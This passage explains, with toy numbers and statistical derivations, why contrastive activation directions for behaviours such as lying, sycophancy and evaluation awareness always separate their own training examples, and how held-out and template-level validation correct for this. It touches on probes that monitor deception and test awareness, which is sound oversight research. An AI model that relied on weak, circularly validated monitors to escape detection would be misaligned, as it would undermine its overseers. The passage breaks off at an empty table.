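# Circular validation of behavioural directions extracted from contrastive examples

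## What is a contrastive direction, and what is it supposed to show?

A contrastive direction is a vector that researchers compute by comparing a language model's internal state on two sets of texts. One set shows some behaviour, such as lying, flattering the user or refusing a request, and the other does not. The researchers average the internal state over each set and subtract one average from the other. They then use the resulting vector to measure the behaviour or to influence it. Computing a direction takes little time. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, needed less than five minutes on a single graphics processor.

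Showing that the vector represents the behaviour it is named after is harder. A direction built this way must, on average, separate the examples it was built from, so a plot of that separation is not evidence that the direction is related to lying or flattery. Offering such a result as evidence is *circular validation*.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector of several thousand numbers, its *activations*, and it passes that vector through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model). Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms what is there. For a single token, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the arithmetic as

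h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update,

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. Unrolled, this makes h(ℓ) the token's starting vector plus every update so far. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*, a picture that Elhage and colleagues set out in 2021 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research. Nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that honesty, say, occupies a single direction in this space. That is an empirical matter.

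Extracting a direction requires choosing a layer and a token position. The last token is a common choice because attention lets it draw on all the text before it. The layer matters a good deal. In a Llama 2 chat model, Panickssery and colleagues saw no clear grouping of refusing and complying answers at layer 9, but a visible one at layer 10.

### From one contrast pair to a direction

Researchers give the model the same question twice, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", once after an instruction to answer honestly and once after an instruction to answer deceptively. This instruction is the *framing prompt*. The two inputs form a *contrast pair* and are meant to differ only in whether the behaviour is present. Researchers then record the activations at the last token of each input, at the same layer, as h⁺ (honest) and h⁻ (deceptive).

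The difference h⁺ − h⁻ contains every effect that the change of instruction had on the model's state. Some of it may be preparation for a false answer, but some will reflect the word "deceptively" appearing in one prompt, and some will be specific to questions about Australia. Averaging over many questions shrinks the question-specific effects but keeps whatever all the pairs have in common, including the effect of the wording.

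With N pairs, the *difference-of-means direction* is

d = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ),

which equals the mean activation on the positive examples minus the mean activation on the negative ones. In that second form the examples need not come in pairs at all. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, wanted a direction for backtracking, where a reasoning model abandons one approach and tries another. They had no matched counterparts, so they subtracted the mean over their whole dataset from the mean over the passages that showed backtracking.

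Published contrast pairs vary in how much of the behaviour they contain. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues built the pairs for their honesty direction by telling the model to pretend to be "an honest" or "a dishonest" person making statements about the world, then following both instructions with the same true statement, so neither half of the pair contains a lie. Panickssery and colleagues instead used two copies of a multiple-choice question, and appended the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour to one and the letter of the opposite answer to the other.

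A toy case with two-number activations and three questions makes the arithmetic visible.

| Question | Honest h⁺ | Deceptive h⁻ | Difference | Honest score | Deceptive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | (4, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 8 | 4 |
| Boiling point of water | (7, 3) | (5, 4) | (2, −1) | 14 | 10 |
| Author of *Emma* | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | 6 | 2 |

The mean of the three differences is d = (2, 0). Each score in the last two columns is a *projection*, the dot product of an activation with d, which here is twice the activation's first number.

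### Reading, steering and keeping score

Researchers use a direction in two ways. In *reading*, they run the model on new text, project the activation onto d and treat the result as a score for the behaviour. In *steering*, they replace the activation h with h + αd while the model runs, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. Steering with a difference of means over many contrast pairs is called *contrastive activation addition* (CAA). In one of Panickssery and colleagues' examples, a user proposes eating only dessert for every meal. Llama 2 calls this a great idea when twice the sycophancy vector is added at layer 13, and recommends a balanced diet when the same amount is subtracted.

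Researchers often use the same vector both to score a model's state and to steer the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) extracted a direction from 16 contrast pairs, used it to score how far a model's state reflects being under test, and then rescaled it to steer the model.

Two numbers commonly summarise how well a direction separates positive from negative examples. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of contrast pairs in which the positive member scores higher than its partner. In the toy table that is three out of three, or 100%. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the pairing. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. In the toy table, the honest answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible comparisons.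 The two exceptions occur because the deceptive answer about boiling water (10) scores higher than the honest answers about Australia (8) and *Emma* (6). The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78.

The gap between 100% and 0.78 arises because scores also depend on the question. The boiling-water question scores high under either instruction, but comparing each example only with its partner hides this. Zou and colleagues tested directions for probability and risk by picking the higher-scoring scenario in each test pair, which gave the correct answer about 93% of the time for probability and 91% for risk. Those results are good for pairwise comparison, but a deployed monitor has to score a single text without a partner. AUROC is closer to that task, though it doesn't determine what score should trigger an alarm.

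### Other directions from the same data

Writers use "difference of means" loosely. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) points out that several well-known methods cited under that name do something else. One subtracts a single pair without averaging, and another shifts the outputs of attention heads instead of the residual stream. Two alternatives matter most here because they can produce a different direction from the same examples.

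Zou and colleagues take the first *principal component* of the paired differences, the axis along which those differences vary most. This axis has no inherent direction, so someone must then choose which end means "honest". *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, flips the axis if the negative examples score higher on average than the positive ones.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show how using the first principal component of the differences can fail. If every positive activation equals its negative partner plus one constant vector v*, the mean of the differences is exactly v*, but their first principal component is undefined because the differences do not vary. With a little added noise, the component follows the noise. In the toy table, all three differences share a shift of 2 in the first number and vary only in the second,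 so the first principal component is (0, 1), at right angles to the shift. Scores along it give an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

This argument applies when all the differences run from negative to positive, as they do in Im and Li's description of the method. Zou and colleagues' own formula for behaviours such as honesty first reverses the sign of every other difference. A constant shift then alternates between v* and −v*, so the differences vary along the correct axis. In the toy data, the reversal brings the principal component to within eight degrees of d. The reversal does not help when something else varies more than the behaviour, as often happens with multiple-choice pairs. If the answer showing the behaviour is sometimes A and sometimes B, each difference includes a large contribution from the answer letter, and the sign of that contribution changes from pair to pair. Taking the mean cancels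 most of it, but the principal component may pick out little else.

Im and Li also compared the methods on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, steering at the same layer each time. On the refusal questions, the model gave the target answer an average probability of 88% with the mean difference, 79% with a classifier's direction and 64% with the principal component. The mean difference came first on all seven behaviours. They also present a theorem that the mean difference is the optimal steering vector, but only in the sense that it minimises the average squared distance between each shifted negative activation and its positive partner. Any mean has this property, and the objective does not include the model's output. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage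 points, depending on the behaviour.

The other alternative is to train a *linear classifier*, such as logistic regression, to find the direction that best separates the two classes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why this direction may differ from that of the feature of interest. If a second feature varies within both classes, and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, it adds noise to the truth score. Training reduces that noise by tilting the classifier's direction away from the second feature, which separates the classes better but aligns less exactly with the line from false to true.

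Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the directions that best detect a concept also steer it best. They built a family of directions ranging from the plain mean difference to one corrected for the spread within each class, and tested it for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best corrected direction classified held-out examples with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked better with directions nearer the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction that classified best moved the model's answers only 21–64% as far as the mean difference did, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, so how much steering is lost depends on the concept.

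### Four claims about a direction

A paper's claim to have found "the honesty direction" may mean that the direction separates the examples it was extracted from, that it separates new examples, that it tracks the behaviour, or that the model uses it.

Separation of the original examples comes with the construction, at least on average, and would appear if the labels meant nothing.

A direction can fail to separate new examples, so it is informative when one succeeds. Zou and colleagues' honesty direction separated held-out "honest" and "dishonest" examples with over 90% accuracy. But those examples used the same pair of instructions as the ones used to extract the direction, so a direction that detected only the word "dishonest" would also have separated them.

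To track the behaviour, the score must rise when the behaviour occurs and stay low when it does not, however someone words the prompt. Similarly, Panickssery and colleagues check that activations separate by behaviour before trusting a dataset, because activations from their multiple-choice pairs always separate by answer letter, which they call letter clustering. Marks and Tegmark report that in plain statements about which country a city is in, truth correlates with how probable the model finds the statement (0.85 in the largest Llama 2 model). In negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the correlation is −0.63. A direction that followed probability instead of truth could therefore do well on any number of new plain statements and then fail on the negated ones.

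Testing whether the model uses the direction requires an intervention, because the question is causal. Marks and Tegmark added their truth direction to the activations of false statements, which closed 85% of the gap between the model's "true" and "false" verdicts. Subtracting it from the activations of true statements closed 97%. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a toolkit for such experiments, repeated both and got 88% and 98%.

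A direction that accurately predicts a concept does not necessarily influence the model's behaviour. When Zou and colleagues tested directions for utility (roughly, how pleasant a situation is), logistic regression gave the most accurate one, but strengthening or suppressing it changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. Li, Patel and colleagues had already suspected the same of truthfulness in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), intervening along a direction that predicted truth across many domains even shifted the model slightly away from correct answers (−0.07 in log-probability), while directions specific to one domain shifted it slightly towards them (+0.05 on average).

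## Why does the direction always separate the examples it was built from?

The direction separates its own examples because each of them helped to set it. Take n contrast pairs. Write dᵢ for the difference within pair i, and m for the mean of these differences, which is the direction itself. The dot product dᵢ·m is then the positive example's score minus its partner's, and pair i comes out in the right order whenever that number is above zero. Averaged over all the pairs, it is

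(1/n) Σ dᵢ·m = [(1/n) Σ dᵢ]·m = m·m = ‖m‖²,

where ‖m‖ is the length of m. A squared length cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the differences cancel exactly. Nothing about language models or honesty enters the argument. If someone tossed a coin for each pair to decide which member to call honest, the average gap would still be positive (barring an exact cancellation).

The same holds when the examples are not paired. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, give the general result that projecting two groups onto the unit vector joining their means leaves the distance between those means unchanged.

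### Two pairs that disagree

Suppose there are only two pairs, with differences d₁ = (3, 1) and d₂ = (−1, 2). Their mean is m = (1, 1.5). The projections are d₁·m = 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and d₂·m = −1 + 3 = 2. Both are positive, so m orders both pairs correctly and the in-sample pairwise accuracy is 100%. The average projection is 3.25, which is ‖m‖², as it must be.

But d₁·d₂ = −3 + 2 = −1, so a direction built from either pair alone puts the other pair in the wrong order. The direction built from both pairs still gets a perfect score on them.

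Writing out the projection shows how this can happen:

dᵢ·m = (1/n) [ ‖dᵢ‖² + Σ dᵢ·dⱼ ], with the sum over all the other pairs j.

For the first pair that is ½(10 − 1) = 4.5, and for the second ½(5 − 1) = 2. The term ‖dᵢ‖² is the pair's product with itself, so it is always positive and gives no evidence that the pairs have anything in common. That evidence can come only from the cross products dᵢ·dⱼ, and the single cross product here is negative.

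The algebra guarantees only that the average projection of the differences onto the direction is positive. If 100 pairs have one-number activations, and one difference is 1,000 while the other 99 are −1 each, the mean is 9.01. The average projection is then positive, but 99 of the 100 pairs are in the wrong order. In-sample pairwise accuracy can therefore be very low in one dimension, though it almost never is when activations are thousands of numbers long.

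### Why nearly every single pair comes out right

In high dimensions, a random vector has a large dot product with itself and comparatively small dot products with other random vectors. Gorban and Tyukin (2017) show in *Stochastic Separation Theorems* that, for 2.7 million random points in a 100-dimensional ball, with more than 99% probability a hyperplane perpendicular to any point's vector can separate that point from all the others.

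Now let the pair differences be pure noise: p independent numbers each, with mean 0 and variance 1. The self-product ‖dᵢ‖² is close to p. Each cross product is zero on average and has a typical size of √p, and the n − 1 of them add up to something of typical size √(p(n − 1)), as likely negative as positive. Pair i comes out wrong only if that sum falls below −p. Dividing p by √(p(n − 1)) gives the number of standard deviations this takes, so the in-sample pairwise accuracy of pure noise is about

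Φ(√(p/(n − 1))),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so p = 4,096. With 100 pairs, the square root of p divided by the number of pairs is 6.4, and the chance that any given pair is classified wrongly is less than one in ten billion. Accuracy is still 98% with 1,000 pairs and 74% with 10,000. It would take about 260,000 pairs for accuracy to fall to 55%.

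Using AUROC doesn't avoid the problem. For noise with n unpaired examples in each class, the in-sample AUROC follows the same formula, because the two class means lie about √(2p/n) apart by chance, while the spread within each class along the line between them is only about 1.

### Correlated activations and effective dimension

Real activations are not p independent numbers. Many coordinates move together, which leaves noise fewer ways to vary and weakens the effect. Let Σ now stand for the covariance matrix of the differences, the table of how each pair of coordinates varies together, and let tr be the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The self-product is then about tr Σ, and the variance of a cross product is tr(Σ²). Running the same argument replaces p with the *effective dimension*

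(tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

Statisticians also call this the participation ratio. It equals 1 when all the variation lies along a single line, and the number of dimensions when the variation is equal in every direction (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026).

The table gives the in-sample pairwise accuracy of pure noise, calculated with the formula. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses a direction built from sixteen pairs.

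| Effective dimension | 16 pairs | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 62% | 54% |
| 50 | 97% | 76% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Measurements so far suggest that the upper rows apply to language models. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained several copies of a 12-layer model with activations of 768 numbers. The effective dimension of its residual stream fell to roughly ten in the middle layers and rose to seventy or more at the last. A small model may not be typical, but *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examined eighteen models of 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that the effective dimension of the two subspaces it measured did not grow with the width of the model. These numbers are only a rough guide, because both papers measured activations on their own texts rather than the differences within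 the contrast pairs used to build a direction.

If Oskin's figures are even roughly right, though, an in-sample accuracy of 99% from 100 pairs may well be far above what noise would give, so the usual complaint that "anything separates in 4,096 dimensions" is too hasty. The figures also imply that the noise level changes from layer to layer. With 100 examples per class, meaningless labels would give an in-sample AUROC of about 0.62 in the middle of the network and 0.80 at the end. A researcher who plots in-sample separation against depth could see a rising curve and conclude that the model forms the concept late, when only the effective dimension has risen.

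Plugging the observed covariance into the formula badly underestimates the effective dimension when there are few pairs, because n differences can vary in at most n − 1 dimensions. For independent noise with p = 4,096 and n = 100, the plug-in estimate is about 97, which predicts an in-sample accuracy of 84%, while the true accuracy is practically 100%. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole calculation is safer.

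### How much noise adds to the direction's length

The same self-products make the direction too long. Let μ be the true mean difference, the one that infinitely many pairs would give. The observed mean m is μ plus the average of n noise vectors. Noise is as likely to point along μ as against it, so the cross term vanishes in expectation, but the squared length of the noise does not:

E‖m‖² = ‖μ‖² + tr Σ / n,

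where E stands for the expected value. Since ‖m‖² is also the average in-sample gap between positive and negative scores, tr Σ / n is the amount by which noise inflates that gap.

With 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1 and 100 pairs, the inflation is about 41. If the real shift has length 2 (‖μ‖² = 4), the expected squared length of m is 45, of which more than 90% is noise, and the cosine between m and the true direction is only about 0.3. In-sample accuracy is still essentially 100%, but on fresh pairs m would get about 72% right, while the true direction would get 98%. The inflation can therefore hide a poor estimate of a real shift, as well as make a shift appear where there is none.

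If the differences between n pairs are pure noise, the mean difference m is about 1/√n times as long as a typical pair difference, which is a tenth for 100 pairs and a quarter for 16. A mean difference no longer than that isn't evidence of a shared shift.

Statisticians have known how to correct for this since 1996, when Bai and Saranadasa proposed subtracting an estimate of the trace term from the squared distance between two sample means. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, observed that the self-products contribute nothing useful to the test, so they left them out and averaged the cross products. The result is unbiased, and their test works however large the dimension is relative to the sample, given some conditions on the covariance. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026)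 describes their test as the standard benchmark for differences spread over many coordinates.

Applied to the two pairs above, either correction gives −1. A true squared length cannot be negative, but an unbiased estimate of one can be, and a value below zero means that the data show no common shift at all. The uncorrected figure was 3.25. (Leave-one-out scoring removes the inflation in the same way, by dropping each pair's product with itself.)

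Neuroscientists encountered this problem when measuring the distance between two patterns of brain activity. *Representational models* explains that the measured distances are too large because the noise terms are squared and summed. The usual remedy is to estimate the difference vector twice from separate data and take the dot product of the two estimates. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds that the bias is uneven when some conditions are noisier than others, so the pattern of distances can reflect the design of the experiment. The same bias affects comparisons between the lengths of behavioural directions. A sycophancy vector from 50 pairs will tend to be longer than a refusal vector from 1,000, even if the model represents the two behaviours equally strongly.

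### Trained classifiers

A linear classifier's in-sample results are even weaker evidence than those of a difference of means, because the classifier is fitted to separate the examples. A threshold can always split two points on a line, and a line can always split three non-collinear points in a plane, however the points are labelled. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, a 2009 paper on brain imaging by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, gives the general rule that a flat boundary can perfectly split n points in n − 1 dimensions under any labelling, as long as the points are in general position (no three on one line, no four in one plane, and so on). Separability is then no evidence that the two classes differ. With 4,096 coordinates, the rule covers any dataset of up to 4,097 examples, which is larger than most sets of contrast pairs.

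Correlation between coordinates does not help here as it did with the mean. Even when the effective dimension is low, so that most of the variance lies in a few directions, a classifier can separate the classes by putting a large weight on a direction with hardly any variance. Penalising large weights limits this. In logistic regression with classes of equal size, a very heavy penalty turns the learned direction into the difference of means, so the noise formula applies again.

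### Plots of the training examples

Papers often show the separation by plotting the positive and negative examples along the direction in different colours. Wei and colleagues drew two samples of 50 from the same 1,000-dimensional normal distribution, trained a linear classifier to tell them apart, and plotted both along the resulting direction. The samples formed two well-separated clouds. When they shuffled the labels, retrained and plotted again, the clouds were just as far apart. Using the difference between the sample means as the direction would have given a similar result on such data, with the two centres about six standard deviations apart.

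When there are more dimensions than examples, some directions give every training example of a class exactly the same value, as *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) describes. A plot of the training examples along such a direction shows two spikes with nothing between them.

Wei and colleagues turned their shuffling into a test. They compute the direction and the separation, then shuffle the labels many times, recompute the direction each time, and check whether the real separation is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones. Recomputing the direction is essential because it gives the shuffled labels the same chance to fit the noise. For contrast pairs, the equivalent test randomly flips which member of each pair counts as positive. The resulting sign-randomised directions also serve as baselines for steering.

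The choice of measure matters. In one of their simulations, two samples with equal means but differently shaped distributions looked indistinguishable when the measure was the gap between projected means, but clearly different when that gap was divided by the spread. AUROC also depends on spread, so a significant AUROC result could mean that deceptive prompts produce more scattered activations than honest ones, with no shift between them.

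Shuffling can also understate strong effects. Yang, Hannig and colleagues (2021), in *Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations*, compared cancer types by the activity of 12,478 genes and measured how many standard deviations the real separation lay above the shuffled ones. In simulations with the mean-difference direction, this score first rose and then fell as they increased the true difference. It fell because an ordinary shuffle often puts more of one true group on one side, so some of the real difference enters the baseline. They recommend balanced shuffles, in which each shuffled group takes equal shares from both true groups.

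Outperforming shuffled labels is a weak test, because it shows only that the two sets of activations differ by more than chance. There was little doubt of that with contrast pairs, since one set of prompts contains an instruction to deceive and the other doesn't.

### Double dipping in neuroscience

Brain imaging researchers argued publicly about this kind of error around 2009. Like activation researchers, they had thousands of measurements per example but few examples, and they wanted to know which combination of measurements carried a signal. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), each measurement comes from a voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the term *double dipping* for choosing voxels and testing them on the same data.

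Their main example began with real scans. People in the scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the scans to pick voxels that responded differently between any two conditions. They then ran what looks like a proper test, training a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy.

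They then replaced the scans with random numbers, repeated every step, and got equivalent results. The split into halves came too late to prevent this, because the voxels had already been chosen for behaving consistently across both halves.

When the researchers chose the voxels without looking at the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and was still significant. Nobody could have told from the uncorrected results that only the object finding was genuine.

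A second experiment, a simulation, is perhaps closer to the usual situation with language models, where some real difference exists. The researchers placed an active region in artificial data and made it respond equally to conditions A and B, but not to C or D. They searched for voxels where activity was higher in A than in D, with a strict correction for multiple tests, and found the region in the right place. In the selected voxels, however, A seemed to produce more activity than B, because the selection favoured voxels where noise happened to raise A relative to D. A test at the 5% level reported this non-existent difference in 20 of 100 runs.

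Computing a difference of means is also a form of selection. Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat weighting as continuous selection, in which the analyst assigns each voxel a number instead of keeping or dropping it. The vector m weights each coordinate of the activation by its average difference between the classes, including any difference due to noise.

The researchers found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 (42%) of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Another 20 papers gave too little detail to judge. The researchers did not conclude that all 57 were wrong, since a paper's main claim might not rest on the distorted figure and the distortion might be small. The problem had not gone away ten years later, when Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) included circular analysis in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, explaining that it "recruits the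 noise" to inflate the result.

The remedy in the 2009 paper is to select on one set of data and test on an independent set. Cross-validation, in which each example is held out for testing once, is acceptable if the analyst repeats the selection in every round. For a behavioural direction, this means recomputing the mean and choosing the layer, token position and sign again each time. Selection and testing can use the same data only if the researcher can show that the test statistic is independent of the selection when there is no effect.

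### What in-sample figures can still describe

Kriegeskorte and colleagues reject the defence that an in-sample plot is merely descriptive, because the selection distorts the description itself. They would accept an illustration of a hypothesis, even a hand-drawn one, as long as nobody presents it as data. As a last resort, they suggest printing a visible mark on every biased result.

This seems a little too strict for a difference of means. Much of the objection is that the size of the distortion is usually unknown, but here the noise formula and the shuffled labels give it quite directly. Reporting in-sample accuracy next to its value under shuffled labels is not misleading, though it supports only a modest claim.

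A poor in-sample result is more informative than a good one. Every step of the construction helps the direction separate its own examples, so if it fails on those, it is unlikely to do better on others. In-sample scores can also show variation unrelated to the behaviour, as they did for the boiling-water question in the toy table.

The pairs' projections onto the direction are less useful for finding mistakes in the data than one might expect. The earlier example had 100 pairs and a real shift of length 2 among 4,096 noisy coordinates. If the labels of one pair are swapped, its cross products with the other pairs lower its projection by about 4, but its product with itself raises it by about 41, so the mislabelled pair still appears to be in the right order.

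In-sample separation may also help to predict a separately measured result. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examined 36 datasets of behaviours and projected each dataset's activations onto its difference-of-means line. Datasets with a wider gap between the two classes, relative to their spread, tended to have larger average steering effects and fewer examples that moved the wrong way. The evidence in that case comes from the steering results. Inflation of the in-sample gap does little harm to this comparison if it is about equal across the datasets, which requires similar numbers of examples and similar effective dimensions.

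## What does leaving one example out fix, and what does it miss?

Leaving a pair out while computing the direction removes that pair's product with itself, which is the term that made the in-sample scores too high. For contrast pairs the procedure is:

1. Set pair i aside.
2. Average the differences of the other n − 1 pairs. Call the result m₋ᵢ.
3. Compute the held-out projection dᵢ·m₋ᵢ. Pair i is in the right order if this is above zero.
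4. Put the pair back and repeat with the next one.

The language model has to process each example only once, because the activations stay the same throughout. Even the averages need no recomputing. Since nm = dᵢ + (n − 1)m₋ᵢ, the held-out projection is

dᵢ·m₋ᵢ = (n dᵢ·m − ‖dᵢ‖²) / (n − 1).

For the earlier two pairs that disagree, this gives a held-out accuracy of zero.

### An unbiased estimate of the shift

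Averaged over all pairs, the held-out projection is

(1/n) Σ dᵢ·m₋ᵢ = [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ dᵢ·dⱼ, with the sum over all i ≠ j.

Write each difference as the true shift plus noise, dᵢ = μ + εᵢ, where the noise averages zero and is independent from pair to pair. Then

dᵢ·dⱼ = ‖μ‖² + μ·εⱼ + εᵢ·μ + εᵢ·εⱼ.

The last three terms are zero in expectation, so the held-out average is an unbiased estimate of ‖μ‖² for any number of pairs, dimension or covariance. Leaving one pair out therefore removes exactly the inflation of tr Σ / n. The result is the average of cross products that Chen and Qin use in their test.

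In the earlier case of 100 pairs and 4,096 noisy coordinates, leaving out the pair being scored lowers the average projection from about 45 to about 4, give or take 1. Pairwise accuracy drops to about 72%, the same as on fresh pairs. Pairs with swapped labels, which in-sample scoring almost never revealed, now come out in the wrong order about 72% of the time. But about 28% of correctly labelled pairs do too, so this is still a poor way to find labelling mistakes.

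The held-out scores are not independent, because the product d₁·d₂, for example, enters the scores of both pair 1 and pair 2. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) traces the variance of such estimates to the two roles of each observation, which is tested itself and also helps to fit the models that test the others. For pure noise, the true variance of the average projection is twice the value calculated by treating the n scores as independent. In high dimensions, an ordinary t-test on those scores at the 5% level would then find a non-existent shift about 17% of the time. Randomly flipping the signs of the pairs and repeating the whole leave-one-out procedure gives a sounder reference distribution.

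### Why both members of a pair must go

Leaving out single examples can give different results from leaving out whole pairs. In the toy table of honest and deceptive answers, leaving out whole pairs ranks the honest answer above the deceptive one for all three questions. If only the honest answer about boiling water, (7, 3), is left out, the two remaining honest examples and all three deceptive ones give the direction (0.83, −0.5), and the missing answer scores 4.3. If only its deceptive partner, (5, 4), is left out, the direction is (3.17, 1) and the partner scores 19.8, so the deceptive answer now ranks far above the honest one.

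The two answers in a pair share part of their activation because they answer the same question. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) models each activation as a question term plus terms for the properties of interest, so subtracting one answer's activation from the other's cancels the question term exactly. If only one answer is left out, its partner remains, with the same question term and the opposite label, and pulls the left-out answer's score towards the wrong class.

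Trained classifiers have a further problem, even when the examples are not paired. Suppose there are ten positive and ten negative examples. Leaving out a positive makes 9 of the remaining 19 positive (47%), while leaving out a negative makes it 10 of 19 (53%), so the share of positives in the training set reveals the label of the missing example. Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025) call this *distributional bias* in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. They demonstrated it with a dummy predictor that ignores the examples' features and outputs minus the share of positives in its training set. Its AUROC is 1 on any dataset.

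Real classifiers err in the opposite direction. When the evidence is weak, they predict a probability close to the share of positives in the training data, which is lower when the left-out example is positive. On random features with random labels, where a fair test would average an AUROC of 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23 (standard deviation 0.13). Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers both averaged 0.48.

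This bias usually makes a classifier look worse than it is, but it can still produce a false finding. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) describes how papers on evaluation awareness commonly report how far the AUROC is from 0.5 in either direction. By that convention, an AUROC of 0.23 on random data counts the same as 0.77.

The bias also distorts tuning. In Austin, Pe'er and Korem's 2024 preprint of the same work, logistic regression with a heavy penalty on large weights had an AUROC of 0 on random data, compared with 0.48 with the lightest penalty. Choosing the penalty by leave-one-out therefore favours light penalties. This biases the choice against the difference of means, the simpler direction, because a very heavy penalty turns logistic regression into it.

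The fix is to remove a random example of the opposite class along with each test example, which keeps the class balance constant. On random data, this brought logistic regression back to 0.5. On small samples that Austin and colleagues took from 49 public datasets, it raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. With contrast pairs, leaving out the whole pair keeps the classes balanced and also removes the shared question term.

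AUROC requires one more precaution, because it compares positive examples with negative examples from other pairs, and each held-out pair is scored with a slightly different direction. Statisticians use *leave-pair-out*, which leaves out any one positive and any one negative example and compares them under the same fitted model. O'Connell and Speiser found that, under reasonable conditions, this has the smallest variance of any such scheme for AUROC. For contrast pairs, it should leave out all examples from both questions, since otherwise the partners of the held-out examples still help determine the direction. With 100 pairs, this requires 4,950 directions, each computed by a subtraction.

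### Pairs that share a template

The proof of unbiasedness assumed that the noise is independent from pair to pair. Researchers often write many items from one template, such as "What is the capital of …?", or have one author or one language model write them all. Each difference then has a part that belongs to its template:

dᵢ = μ + (template part) + εᵢ.

Two pairs from different templates still have an expected product of ‖μ‖². For two pairs from the same template it is ‖μ‖² + τ², where τ² is the average squared length of the template part. If every template supplies k of the n pairs, the expected held-out average is

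‖μ‖² + τ² (k − 1)/(n − 1).

With ten templates of ten pairs each, one in eleven cross products involves two pairs from the same template. In the example with 4,096 noisy coordinates, a template part with a squared length of 44 would account for only about 1% of the variation between differences, but it would add 4 to the estimate of the squared shift, doubling it. Leaving out all ten pairs of a template together removes the excess. But if every pair comes from the same template, all the cross products include that template's part, and no way of splitting the data can separate it from μ.

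The same dependence makes results look more certain than they are. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives the example of two rats from a population whose true mean is 50, with ten measurements on each. A test that treats the 20 measurements as independent rejects the true mean with a p-value of about three in ten million, while a test on the two rats' averages gives a p-value of 0.29. Taking more measurements on each rat would only make the estimates for those two rats more precise.

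Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a guide to validation methods, give a rough conversion. N examples in groups of k, with correlation ρ inside each group, are worth about

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If 200 contrast pairs come from ten templates and the correlation is 0.6, they are worth about 16. The number falls towards ten, the number of templates, as the correlation approaches 1.

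One of the guide's worked examples uses 600 short segments from 30 people's electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical brain activity from the scalp. Accuracy is 97% when the split ignores who each segment came from, and 71% when all of a person's segments are held out together. These figures are invented for teaching, but measured ones are similar. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (Geethapriya and Pattabiraman, 2026) trained classifiers to recognise attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in recordings from 121 children. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, had 90.0% accuracy when segments were split at random and 65.6% when whole children were held out. A convolutional neural network fell only from 75.2% to 72.7%. The random split therefore inflated both scores and made the support vector machine look better, although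 the convolutional network was more accurate on children it hadn't been trained on.

This error is common. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 63 papers that used deep learning to detect neurological or psychiatric conditions, and most had split the data by segment.

### The ladder of withheld units

Any feature that the training pairs and the test pairs share can produce a good held-out score. A researcher can rule out such features by withholding larger units.

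| Unit withheld | What both sides may still share | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
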